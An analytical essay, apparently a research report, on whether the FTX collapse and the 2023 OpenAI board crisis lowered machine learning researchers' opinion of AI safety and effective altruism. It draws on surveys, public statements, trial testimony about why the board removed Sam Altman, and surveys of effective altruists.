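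The largest survey from after the board crisis used quite different questions. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take part. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 complete responses. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started the survey; the responses analysed come to about 4% of the invitations. The team published its first results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

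The team also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was the main worry for 3.4%, compared with 5.1% for hype. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were less likely to name hype than those who did not (2% against 10%), and more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%).

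The 3.4% is a narrow count, since another 4% of answers were about alignment and control, and smaller groups named advanced AI, unspecified safety fears or the loss of human agency. Together these categories come to at most 12%, because one answer could fall into several. That is about the size of the largest single category.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) reports a much smaller survey. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. Field gives no dates for the fieldwork, but one of the passages respondents might be asked to read came from *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay, so the survey must have followed both events. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field had contacted, so the respondents were more sympathetic to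 AI safety than ML researchers in general.

Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If nearly everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone can believe that a danger deserves professional attention and that its loudest advocates exaggerate it. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

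Field also tested respondents' knowledge of AI safety concepts. About "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as survival and resources, 70% of the academics knew the name at most. The respondents who knew least about such concepts were also the least concerned. Field concludes that advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. That may be right, but causation could easily run the other way, because people who find a subject silly don't read up on it. Either way, many of these academics had opinions about AI risk without knowing much about the research on it.

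### Why the results seem to disagree

These surveys measured different things, so their results don't show that concern about extinction collapsed after the board crisis. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of AI Impacts' respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A year later, only 3% of the London team's respondents named existential risk.

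A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI eventually causes human extinction, and who is certain that people will misuse it this year, would count towards the alarming figure from AI Impacts. If the London team asked for her one main worry, she would write "misuse" and not count towards the 3%. In the popular account *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, one of the London team, answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes further than the data. The team found that few researchers put existential risk first, but many of the others may still be concerned about it.

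Surveys that ask more similar questions get more similar answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 people how much concern each of 11 possible AI scenarios deserved. False information ranked highest, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe came seventh, behind inequality, authoritarian control and bias. Even in a survey paid for by funders worried about existential risk, ML researchers put more ordinary harms first, and they did so before the board crisis.

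AI Impacts found the same pattern when it asked about the value of the work, with ML researchers quite sympathetic to AI safety in a questionnaire but not necessarily wanting to work on it themselves. In 2023, 54% of respondents called Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in the field. Only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable.

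O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats its respondents as forecasters and steers them towards the subject of extinction by asking for its probability. This is a fair objection, since people who would never have raised the subject have to put a number on it. But asking for a single worry, as the London survey does, leaves out respondents' other worries. AI Impacts argues that the London survey had a lower response rate and does not seem to have measured who failed to respond. The two teams also have different commitments. AI Impacts has long been interested in existential risk, while the London team presents its 3% as a "corrective" to AI safety's focus on the long term. It is safest to compare each survey only with earlier surveys that used the same questions. The London team has no earlier survey, so its results cannot show whether either event changed anyone's mind.

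### The older distrust

For an article on AI safety's insularity, Transformer interviewed two academics who also know the safety field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, and the people worried about existential risk, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

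The article traces this suspicion to how the field developed. Many safety researchers published on LessWrong instead of at conferences. When Krueger asked people outside universities why, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write ML papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Academics who looked at LessWrong found confident claims about how imaginary AIs would reason. According to Krueger, some concluded that its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where beginners know little but are very confident. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so keep rediscovering existing methods.

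Shared funding and friendships made the AI safety community more insular. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024, and a small group of like-minded donors funds many of the programmes that train safety researchers. Funders, grantees and laboratory staff in the San Francisco area often live, work and sleep with one another. Even when everyone acts in good faith, outsiders see possible conflicts of interest, and a few ideas can dominate because outsiders don't get to criticise them.

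Safety researchers can defend publishing without peer review by pointing out that review in machine learning is slow and often bad, and that some reviewers now use ChatGPT to write their reviews. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Somebody who expects superintelligence within a few years has little reason to wait for a conference. But this defence depends on a forecast that sceptical academics reject, so it is unlikely to persuade them.

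The article does not mention FTX or the OpenAI board. It mentions effective altruism as the source of the money and of much of the social circle, but the complaints would make sense even if Bankman-Fried had been honest. Both academics also described a recovery. Krueger said the dismissal of alignment was mostly in the past, and Saphra called safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. If the scandals did serious damage there, either it did not last or excitement about AI soon outweighed it.

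Two people are a small sample, and neither is a typical outsider. Krueger works on AI safety, and AI Impacts thanks both of them for help with its 2023 survey. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Its article was about insularity, so the fact that it does not mention FTX does not mean that academics had forgotten the scandal. Still, the two people's account fits the complaints about speculation and philosophy from Gates's readers, who had little or no time to be influenced by the scandal.

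### The question nobody asked

None of these studies reports a question about effective altruism, FTX or the OpenAI board. Gates's interviews took place in early 2022, before the FTX collapse and the board crisis. AI Impacts kept its questions nearly identical to allow comparison between years, so the 2023 questionnaire was mostly written before FTX collapsed. Field took nine statements for respondents to rate from objections in 42 of Gates's interviews, so those statements could not include objections that researchers formed because of either event.

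The London team's open question is a partial exception, because respondents in the summer of 2024 could have written that effective altruists were what worried them most. None of the 51 categories of answers is about the movement. The nearest may be worries about the norms and direction of AI research, which account for 0.9% of answers, though complaints about effective altruists could also have been categorized under hype or the power of a few actors. Very few ML researchers, then, probably regarded the movement as their biggest worry about AI, but they could still have held it in contempt without worrying about it much.

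The surveys measure how machine learning researchers regard AI safety, but they provide almost no evidence of how researchers regard its advocates. Because AI Impacts promised its respondents anonymity, its results also don't capture any fear researchers have of what their colleagues will think.

Better evidence would have been fairly easy to collect. In 2019 another team put some of its questions to people who had also answered the 2016 survey, which shows that surveys can follow the same researchers over time. A survey team could also describe the same safety grant to everyone and tell a random half that an effective altruist foundation was funding it. The difference in willingness to apply would show how much the association deterred researchers, regardless of how ChatGPT had changed opinions about AI. To measure how much of that effect came from FTX or the board crisis, the team would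 also have needed to run the experiment before November 2022.

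## What AI researchers said and did in public after each event

Researchers risk more by speaking in public than by answering an anonymous survey. After FTX collapsed, the best-known criticism from an AI researcher was an essay by Timnit Gebru. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, almost everyone at the company signed a letter against the directors. Gebru was continuing an older argument, and at least some people signed the letter because they cared about safety, so both are weak evidence that researchers had turned against effective altruism and thought less of AI safety as a result.

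### Gebru's essay

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, helped lead Google's AI ethics team until she lost her job there in 2020. At the end of November 2022 she published "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'" in Wired. She wrote that journalists were scrutinising effective altruism over its ties to Bankman-Fried but had paid less attention to its influence on AI research. She argued that this influence had started a race to build harmful systems in the name of making AI safe.

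Gebru's argument is about money and ideas, and the fraud plays almost no part in it. The argument has some basis, given who helped fund OpenAI and Anthropic. She could have written much the same essay if Bankman-Fried had been honest, and he would then have had more money to spend on the work she objected to.

The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety was also older than the scandal. When Gebru attacked longtermism and AI safety on Twitter, she drew on a 2021 essay by the philosopher Émile Torres. She and Torres also wrote a paper on the ideologies behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a Truthdig conversation about the paper, she said that her main interest had been "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement". The FTX collapse gave her a timely occasion to criticize AI safety and probably a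 larger audience, but nothing suggests that it changed her mind.

*DC vs. Silicon Valley* reports a related complaint from many AI and biosecurity researchers in Washington, who say the movement's billionaire backers are trying to distract officials from bias, privacy and copyright. They, too, object to the movement's priorities and influence, which the collapse of FTX did not create.

Some effective altruists took such critics seriously. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the movement's forum, quotes Gebru on "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit", but its author thinks that she and Margaret Mitchell deserve as much support as possible and that people like them look like natural allies.

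The silence of other researchers is harder to interpret. In November 2022, a public defence of effective altruism could easily sound like a defence of Bankman-Fried. An ML professor had a good reason to stay quiet until the news coverage died down, whether they still thought well of AI safety or had never cared about it.

### The OpenAI staff letter

On 20 November 2023, three days after the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI employees threatened in an open letter to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 signatures from a staff of about 700. By the end of that day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

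The signatories accused the directors of jeopardising OpenAI's mission and complained that the board had offered no written evidence against Altman. They also objected to the directors' suggestion to company executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission (Columbia Journalism Review, *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry*, 2023). The letter did not mention effective altruism.

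By Monday night, all but 23 employees had signed the letter, so most members of OpenAI's two long-term safety teams must have signed unless those teams were very small. Two people who worked on safety have since testified about why they signed, and neither did so to express confidence in Altman.

One of them is Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for superhuman AI. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports her testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. She said she thought Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating. She feared its staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to be even less devoted to safety.

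Ilya Sutskever voted to remove Altman on the Friday and signed the letter on the Monday. He said in court that he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Shortly before the firing, he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying. Since he signed the letter even after writing that memo, a signature is poor evidence that someone trusted Altman, and even weaker evidence that they had stopped caring about safety.

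Both explanations were given years later and may reflect hindsight. Campbell was also a witness for Musk, whose lawyers wanted criticism of Altman. But people voiced the same fear at the time. On the day of the letter, Understanding AI warned that the firing would shift power over AI to companies such as Microsoft and Google, which might be less concerned about safety than OpenAI had been under Altman.

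Money probably mattered as well. Columbia Journalism Review noted that investors had been expected to value OpenAI at nearly $90 billion, and a collapse would have wiped out much of the value of employees' shares. Sutskever testified that he did not worry about his own shares that weekend. But he was a famous co-founder who could easily have found backing elsewhere, so his answer is weak evidence of how an engineer with most of her wealth in the company felt.

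Loyalty to Altman is another plausible reason, though he and his allies also campaigned for support. Board member Tasha McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, so he may have misjudged them, or their feelings may have hardened over the weekend.

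Employees who hadn't signed the letter also came under growing pressure to do so. Once 500 people had signed, the rest had to choose between joining them and staying at a company with hardly anyone left. The last two hundred signatures are therefore very weak evidence of what those employees thought of Altman, and almost no evidence of what they thought of effective altruism. Anger at the process is the easiest motive to document because the signatories put it in writing, but nobody can say how much each of the other motives contributed.

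Some OpenAI researchers later publicly defended the nonprofit mission that the old board had claimed to protect. In 2025 Fortune named nine former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, among the signatories of an open letter against the company's efforts to escape its nonprofit's control. Nine people can't represent the 770 who worked at OpenAI during the crisis, but they show that opposition to the company's commercial turn survived among its researchers after the board's defeat.

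At least one researcher attacked effective altruism itself that week. Nick Cammarata, who had worked on interpretability at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that effective altruists were overwhelmingly self-destructive and that the movement had done him and his friends enormous harm. A commenter on the movement's forum thought this flatly wrong as a general claim, though possibly true of Cammarata's own circle, and noted that the posts had already drawn 500,000 views. Cammarata was criticizing the movement's effect on its members, not rejecting AI safety, which includes interpretability. He probably already held this opinion, and the crisis made him more willing to voice it or gave him a larger audience.

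### How effective altruism got the blame

Within a day of the board's terse announcement, people were using effective altruism to explain Altman's firing, and effective altruists contributed to that explanation. In Larks's *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (2023), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one user pointed out on the Saturday that two of the four remaining directors had ties to the movement. Another wrote that if the board had acted because Altman was taking the company in an unsafe direction, "I'm glad they did this". By Sunday, people on Twitter were sharing part of the discussion. One participant had already warned that the movement might face hostility in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had been one of the places friendliest to it.

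Journalists drew the same connection, with varying confidence. In *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, published in Fortune, Roberts (2023) predicted that the affair would make the movement even less popular, but admitted that it was hard to know how far the movement was responsible. Roberts could not establish whether Sutskever was an effective altruist. Instead, he repeated stories from *The Atlantic* about Sutskever leading colleagues in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" and burning a wooden effigy of a misaligned AI. These stories show that Sutskever took superintelligence very seriously, but many people who do so are not effective altruists.

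Roberts also quoted Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who said that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is a dismissive term for someone who wants to slow AI down.) Armstrong's claim was conditional, but he treated the three labels as describing one group, and anyone who shared that view would have blamed AI safety as well as effective altruism.

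In the Wall Street Journal, *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023) described divisions over effective altruism among employees and executives at AI companies. According to its headline, the movement had also "fueled the blowup at OpenAI". The article also ran as *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (2023), with a subheading that presented Altman's firing as proof of the movement's influence and of its view that AI development must slow down.

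Semafor, a news site, wrote that the AI industry was turning against "its favorite philosophy". It relied mainly on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has put millions into AI companies and into nonprofits linked to effective altruism. Tallinn said that the OpenAI board crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. Semafor presented this as a backer doubting the movement. Taken literally, though, he said only that a well-meaning board is a weak safeguard, and someone very worried about AI could make the same point to argue for regulation.

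There was some evidence that OpenAI's board fired Altman over ideology. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit harm to the public. Columbia Journalism Review relayed reports that Altman had tried to push Helen Toner off the board over an academic paper that he thought was too critical of OpenAI and too favourable to Anthropic. The firing therefore looked like a victory for caution until Altman's reinstatement turned it into a humiliating defeat. The technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote that the crisis "came from trying to slow down AI, and instead it will accelerate it".

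The crisis also prompted journalists to revisit an old disagreement among ML researchers. Columbia Journalism Review named Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as the leader of those who thought predictions of catastrophe overstated the danger. It placed Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about superintelligence, on the other side. Both men had taken their positions before the board acted, so their views are not evidence that the crisis changed researchers' minds.

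### Why the board removed Altman

Two OpenAI executives denied that safety was the reason before most of these articles came out. On the Saturday, Brad Lightcap told staff that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, but to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, wrote that "the board did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Both men needed to calm staff and investors, but the directors had given a similar reason to Lightcap's in a memo on the Sunday, which said that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. All of this was public at least three days before the Wall Street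 Journal's article of 24 November.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing, which the firm attributed to a breakdown of trust. In March 2024 it also ruled out concerns about the pace of development as a cause, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). It found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only its own summary of the findings, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) points out, and the company had an interest in presenting the episode as a personal falling-out. Still, the new board was keen to move on and did not blame its predecessors' ideology.

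Toner and McCauley responded with a statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Toner gave the same explanation in video testimony for the 2026 trial. She described a "pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board, rather than a single cause. She said the decision began when Sutskever approached her with his own worries.

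Toner and McCauley would prefer to be seen as having stood up to a dishonest executive than as having panicked about superintelligence, so their word alone is weak evidence. Sutskever's evidence is more useful because he has no known ties to effective altruism. He testified in a deposition on 1 October 2025, part of which appears in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. His memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He had been considering this for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

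Sutskever thought the request for the memo had most likely come from Adam D'Angelo, the independent director with the weakest connection to effective altruism. D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana, which are ordinary links between technology executives. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever and Murati were among the people who did most to build the case against Altman, and both were senior technical staff with no reported ties to effective altruism.

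It is also difficult to see Sutskever and Toner as members of one ideological faction. He had considered her paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and he once told Altman that he would support removing her.

Murati made similar accusations at the trial. In a video deposition, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She had nevertheless backed his return in 2023 because she believed the company was at risk of falling apart (Particle.news, *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*). Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam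 Altman*). Musk had sued over OpenAI's move away from its original purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman lied to his board.

The evidence suggests that the directors' distrust of Altman was partly related to safety. The lie that Murati and McCauley describe was about a safety review. McCauley also testified that the directors doubted whether they were exercising meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director who thinks AI could kill everyone will reasonably demand more candour from a chief executive than a director of an ordinary software firm would. Beliefs common among effective altruists may have made Toner and McCauley less patient with Altman, even if neither planned to slow AI down.

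People who blamed ideology could also point to what happened after the firing. Executives had warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed that Toner replied that it would be consistent, the remark that had so angered the staff. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them. He also described brief talks that weekend about a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He was very unhappy about the idea, and he recalled Toner as the most supportive director. Toner publicly disputed his account, according to Marketing AI Institute. Whoever is right, these discussions took place after the vote, and the directors may have been looking for a way out of the disaster they had caused rather than pursuing something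 they had in mind when they fired Altman.

The later evidence makes it unlikely that the board acted mainly to slow AI down or to carry out an effective altruist programme, but it also suggests that the directors handled the firing badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had relied on claims from Murati without checking them with the people involved, even though his own memo suggested talking to some of them, and he knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so. ML researchers who concluded in 2023 that AI safety people were fanatics have good reason to reconsider, though those who concluded that AI safety people could not be trusted to run anything could find support in the transcript.

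### Whether the correction reached anyone

Some later coverage dropped the ideological explanation. Sun (2025) wrote in *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* that the crisis "wasn't ideology. It was governance failure." DeepLearning.AI, the education company founded by the ML researcher Andrew Ng, published *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an insider account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Ng has a large audience, so many ML practitioners could have seen the summary, but it does not show what Ng himself thinks of the board or of effective altruism.

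The older explanation has also persisted. During Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked him about Toner's past at Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky's role there, and Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. Nearly two years after the firing, OpenAI's legal team evidently still thought these connections might discredit Toner.

Nobody appears to have asked ML researchers why they think the board removed Altman, so the number who changed their minds is unknown. It is probably small. The firing dominated the technology news for five days, and everyone following it heard the first explanation. The corrections came out over two and a half years, in a company's summary of an unpublished report, a long legal transcript, and testimony that was easy to miss among jokes about Altman's text messages. The readers who looked for them were probably already interested in AI safety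 or OpenAI.

The correction may also have done little for effective altruism's reputation, even among people who saw it. Someone who reads that Murati and Sutskever accused Altman of lying will probably think less of Altman, but has no particular reason to think better of effective altruists unless the article mentions that people once blamed them for the firing.

### Loud researchers and quiet ones

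Gebru, LeCun and Hinton are among the most famous people in AI and have argued about it in public for years, so they are a poor guide to ML researchers in general. Famous critics can still affect a field's standing, because students and colleagues listen to them. But criticism from a researcher who held the same opinion before a scandal, however harsh, is not evidence that the scandal lowered anyone's opinion. That evidence would have to come from researchers who respected AI safety in October 2022 and no longer did by 2024. Few seem to have described such a change publicly, though more may have changed their minds without saying so.

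Some researchers may have had reasons for keeping quiet. One biosecurity researcher in Washington described the effective altruism movement's advance there as "an epic infiltration", but only anonymously, fearing a backlash from funders linked to the movement. Academics who depend on safety grants may likewise have hidden their disgust after FTX. After the board crisis, researchers in Silicon Valley had the opposite incentive, to hide any sympathy for the directors, since most of the people around them were siding with Altman and an employee who defended the board would have been defying nearly every colleague. Public comment therefore probably understates hostility to the movement among people who rely on its money and overstates it among people who work at AI companies.

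## Surveys of AI safety specialists and of effective altruism's leaders and members

After FTX collapsed, effective altruists repeatedly surveyed one another about the damage. By the summer of 2023, most of the movement's leaders wanted more distance between effective altruism and AI safety, as did most of the AI safety specialists who answered a survey that year. They may have thought the association was hurting AI safety, though a senior grantmaker at Open Philanthropy had proposed much the same change four months before the fraud came to light, and the specialists were evenly split in their guesses about what outsiders thought of effective altruism.

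### What insiders thought outsiders saw

In 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, organised the Meta Coordination Forum, a private meeting of leaders. Beforehand, three of the centre's staff, Justen, Base and Li, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nineteen replied, all of whom worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Eight did only technical work, eight worked only on governance, and three did both.

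Thirteen experts answered a question about how people outside effective altruism who do important AI safety work view the movement. Their average answer was 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.0 and a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way. The scale appears to have run from 1 to 7, as in a companion survey of leaders, which would make 4.0 the midpoint. Equal numbers of experts thought outsiders' views were favourable and unfavourable, and several gave neutral answers.

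The experts were more positive about the movement's effect on safety work. Fourteen of them compared equally talented people who do and don't engage with effective altruism, for example by going to its conferences. On average, they thought engagement made safety work somewhat better (4.9). About five credited the movement with good reasoning habits, serious attention to risks and sensible priorities. Others mentioned drawbacks, including "cultiness" and a tendency to steer promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive work.

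Justen and colleagues warned that their results show what "the AI safety experts who are well-known to experienced CEA employees think". The centre's staff are less likely to know an expert who believes the movement makes safety work worse, so the 4.9 is probably too high. The 4.0 concerns outsiders who were already doing important safety work, which would exclude an ML professor whom FTX had put off the whole subject. That average could even have risen if the most hostile outsiders had left. Nobody had asked the same experts before FTX collapsed, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

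Some of the movement's most senior people made a similar guess. In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy convened a working group on whether to recruit people to effective altruism in general or directly to causes such as AI safety. It included MacAskill and staff from the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In an anonymous survey at the end, members rated the damage that FTX and related events had done to the movement's brand on a scale from 0 (none) through 5 (moderate) to 10 (catastrophic). Their answers ranged from 3 to 6 and averaged 4.5. Several members had spent years building that brand, and they all answered off the cuff, having gathered little evidence about how the group's target audiences saw the movement.

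Insiders can also overestimate the damage. They had followed the scandal closely, and many knew people who had lost grants, so they could easily have assumed that outsiders were paying attention too. A contributor to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), a post on the movement's forum, guessed that effective altruists who work in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about "EA drama".

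Effective altruists and alignment researchers also sometimes misjudge what their own colleagues think. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers, asking for their own views and what they expected others in their community to think. The effective altruists predicted that their peers would rate AI and existential risk at 4.43 out of 5 as a promising cause, but the actual average was 3.84. Alignment researchers wrongly expected most of their colleagues to predict artificial general intelligence within five years. They were much better at guessing which technical approaches their colleagues favoured, perhaps because they discuss those constantly. Presumably few of them have discussed effective altruism's reputation with many ML professors, so their guesses about it may be less accurate.

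Such surveys still draw on a narrow circle of people. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk answered questions for *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026). One commenter objected that the invited cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another listed academic machine learning as a separate cluster. Even honest answers from people at such a meeting would reveal little about how researchers in an ordinary computer science department see the movement.

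### What members reported about themselves

Effective altruists can report their own reactions more reliably than other people's. In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, 1,312 of them answered questions about the collapse from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that runs the movement's regular survey of its members. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that respondents rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being at the start of November.

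Respondents' concerns were mostly about people and institutions. The crisis had given 58% of them concerns about effective altruism's central organisations, 48% concerns about the leaders of those organisations, and 25% concerns about the movement's principles. 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% said they were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public.

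Respondents who gave more priority to longtermist causes such as AI risk were less concerned on every measure and less likely to say they would avoid the association. The members most likely to go into AI safety were therefore among the least put off. This finding is mildly reassuring about recruitment from within the movement, but it doesn't cover ML researchers who had never joined. It may also partly reflect loyalty, since the Future Fund had paid for longtermist work.

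The same team ran a smaller survey from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024, starting less than three weeks after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Average satisfaction among its 398 respondents was 6.77, compared with 6.99 shortly after FTX collapsed. Trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism had also fallen slightly. 41% of respondents agreed that the movement had a leadership vacuum, and 22% disagreed.

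Attributing this decline to the board crisis would be a mistake because the second sample was much smaller and was recruited through fewer channels. Respondents also remembered being less satisfied just after the FTX collapse than they were when surveyed, which suggested to the researchers that morale had reached its lowest point sometime in 2023, as more details came out, and had then partly recovered.

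Of the 304 people who explained why they were dissatisfied with effective altruism, 13% named FTX as a very important reason and 4% named the OpenAI board, although the board crisis was only weeks old and FTX had collapsed a year earlier. Slightly more, 16%, complained that the movement paid too much attention to AI, existential risk or longtermism.

Effective altruists' mild reaction to the board crisis is weak evidence of how other people reacted. Many members probably had some sympathy with directors who distrusted Altman. An ML researcher at a company whose staff had sided with him could have formed a much lower opinion of the movement.

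All these surveys also miss people who had left the movement. One reader of the second survey noticed that almost nobody gave the lowest satisfaction score, even though the average had fallen, and suspected that the angriest members were no longer answering. In 2024 the movement's full survey recorded an average satisfaction of 7.11, not statistically different from 7.16 in 2022. The averages may be similar because members forgave their leaders or because those who didn't had left.

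### How far to separate the field from the movement

The accompanying survey of leaders had a much higher response rate than the expert survey. Of the 45 people invited to the forum, 41 replied, mostly in early August 2023. They rated statements about the movement and AI safety from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into effective altruism | 5.7 |
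| Most of the movement's outreach should discuss AI safety as a cause | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should not present the movement's ideas or assume its frameworks | 5.4 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate student groups for effective altruism and AI safety | 5.4 |
| Some of the movement's principles should be a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 |
| AI safety ideas should get more promotion than the movement's other ideas | 4.5 |

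The leaders wanted a mostly one-way separation, in which students who came to AI safety would not have to hear about effective altruism but those who came to effective altruism would still hear about AI safety. Leaders who thought the movement's name had become toxic would have had less reason to keep recruiting people to AI safety through it.

The experts went further, with a majority agreeing that most organisations with an effective altruist brand should drop it if they want to contribute to AI safety. Two experts were content with what the movement's central organisations were doing, provided they did not tie AI safety too closely to effective altruism. Two others worried that the association would grow stronger if the movement put nearly all its resources into AI. The experts also had a practical reason to care what academics thought. Asked which groups the field most needed more of,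 they put information security specialists first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising ML doctoral students.

Most respondents wanted separate student groups at the top 20 universities but were unsure about doing the same at the top 100. They were divided over whether AI safety should adopt some of effective altruism's principles. Governance specialists were much keener than technical specialists to bring in people from outside the movement, but the two groups were so small that the difference may be due to chance.

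The leaders' agreement is weaker evidence than 41 independent opinions would be. In an accompanying anonymous survey, 23 of the invitees rated how much their organisations deferred to Open Philanthropy when setting priorities, averaging 4.4 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). If Open Philanthropy favoured separation, some of the people it funded had a reason to agree.

The OpenAI board crisis does not seem to have made leaders much keener on separating AI safety from the effective altruism movement. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 people at the following year's forum rated the same statements, and support for separate outreach and student groups was about the same. The only statistically significant change was that respondents agreed less that AI safety should be promoted more than the movement's other ideas.

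The comparison could have missed a modest effect. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points in both years, which is typical of the 2023 results, the standard error of the difference between the averages of 41 and 25 people is 1.3 × √(1/41 + 1/25), or 0.33 points. A shift smaller than about two thirds of a point would therefore have been hard to distinguish from chance. The guest list had also changed, and the 2024 organisers chose attendees partly for their involvement in decisions about the movement's brand and funding.

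### Damage control or an older plan

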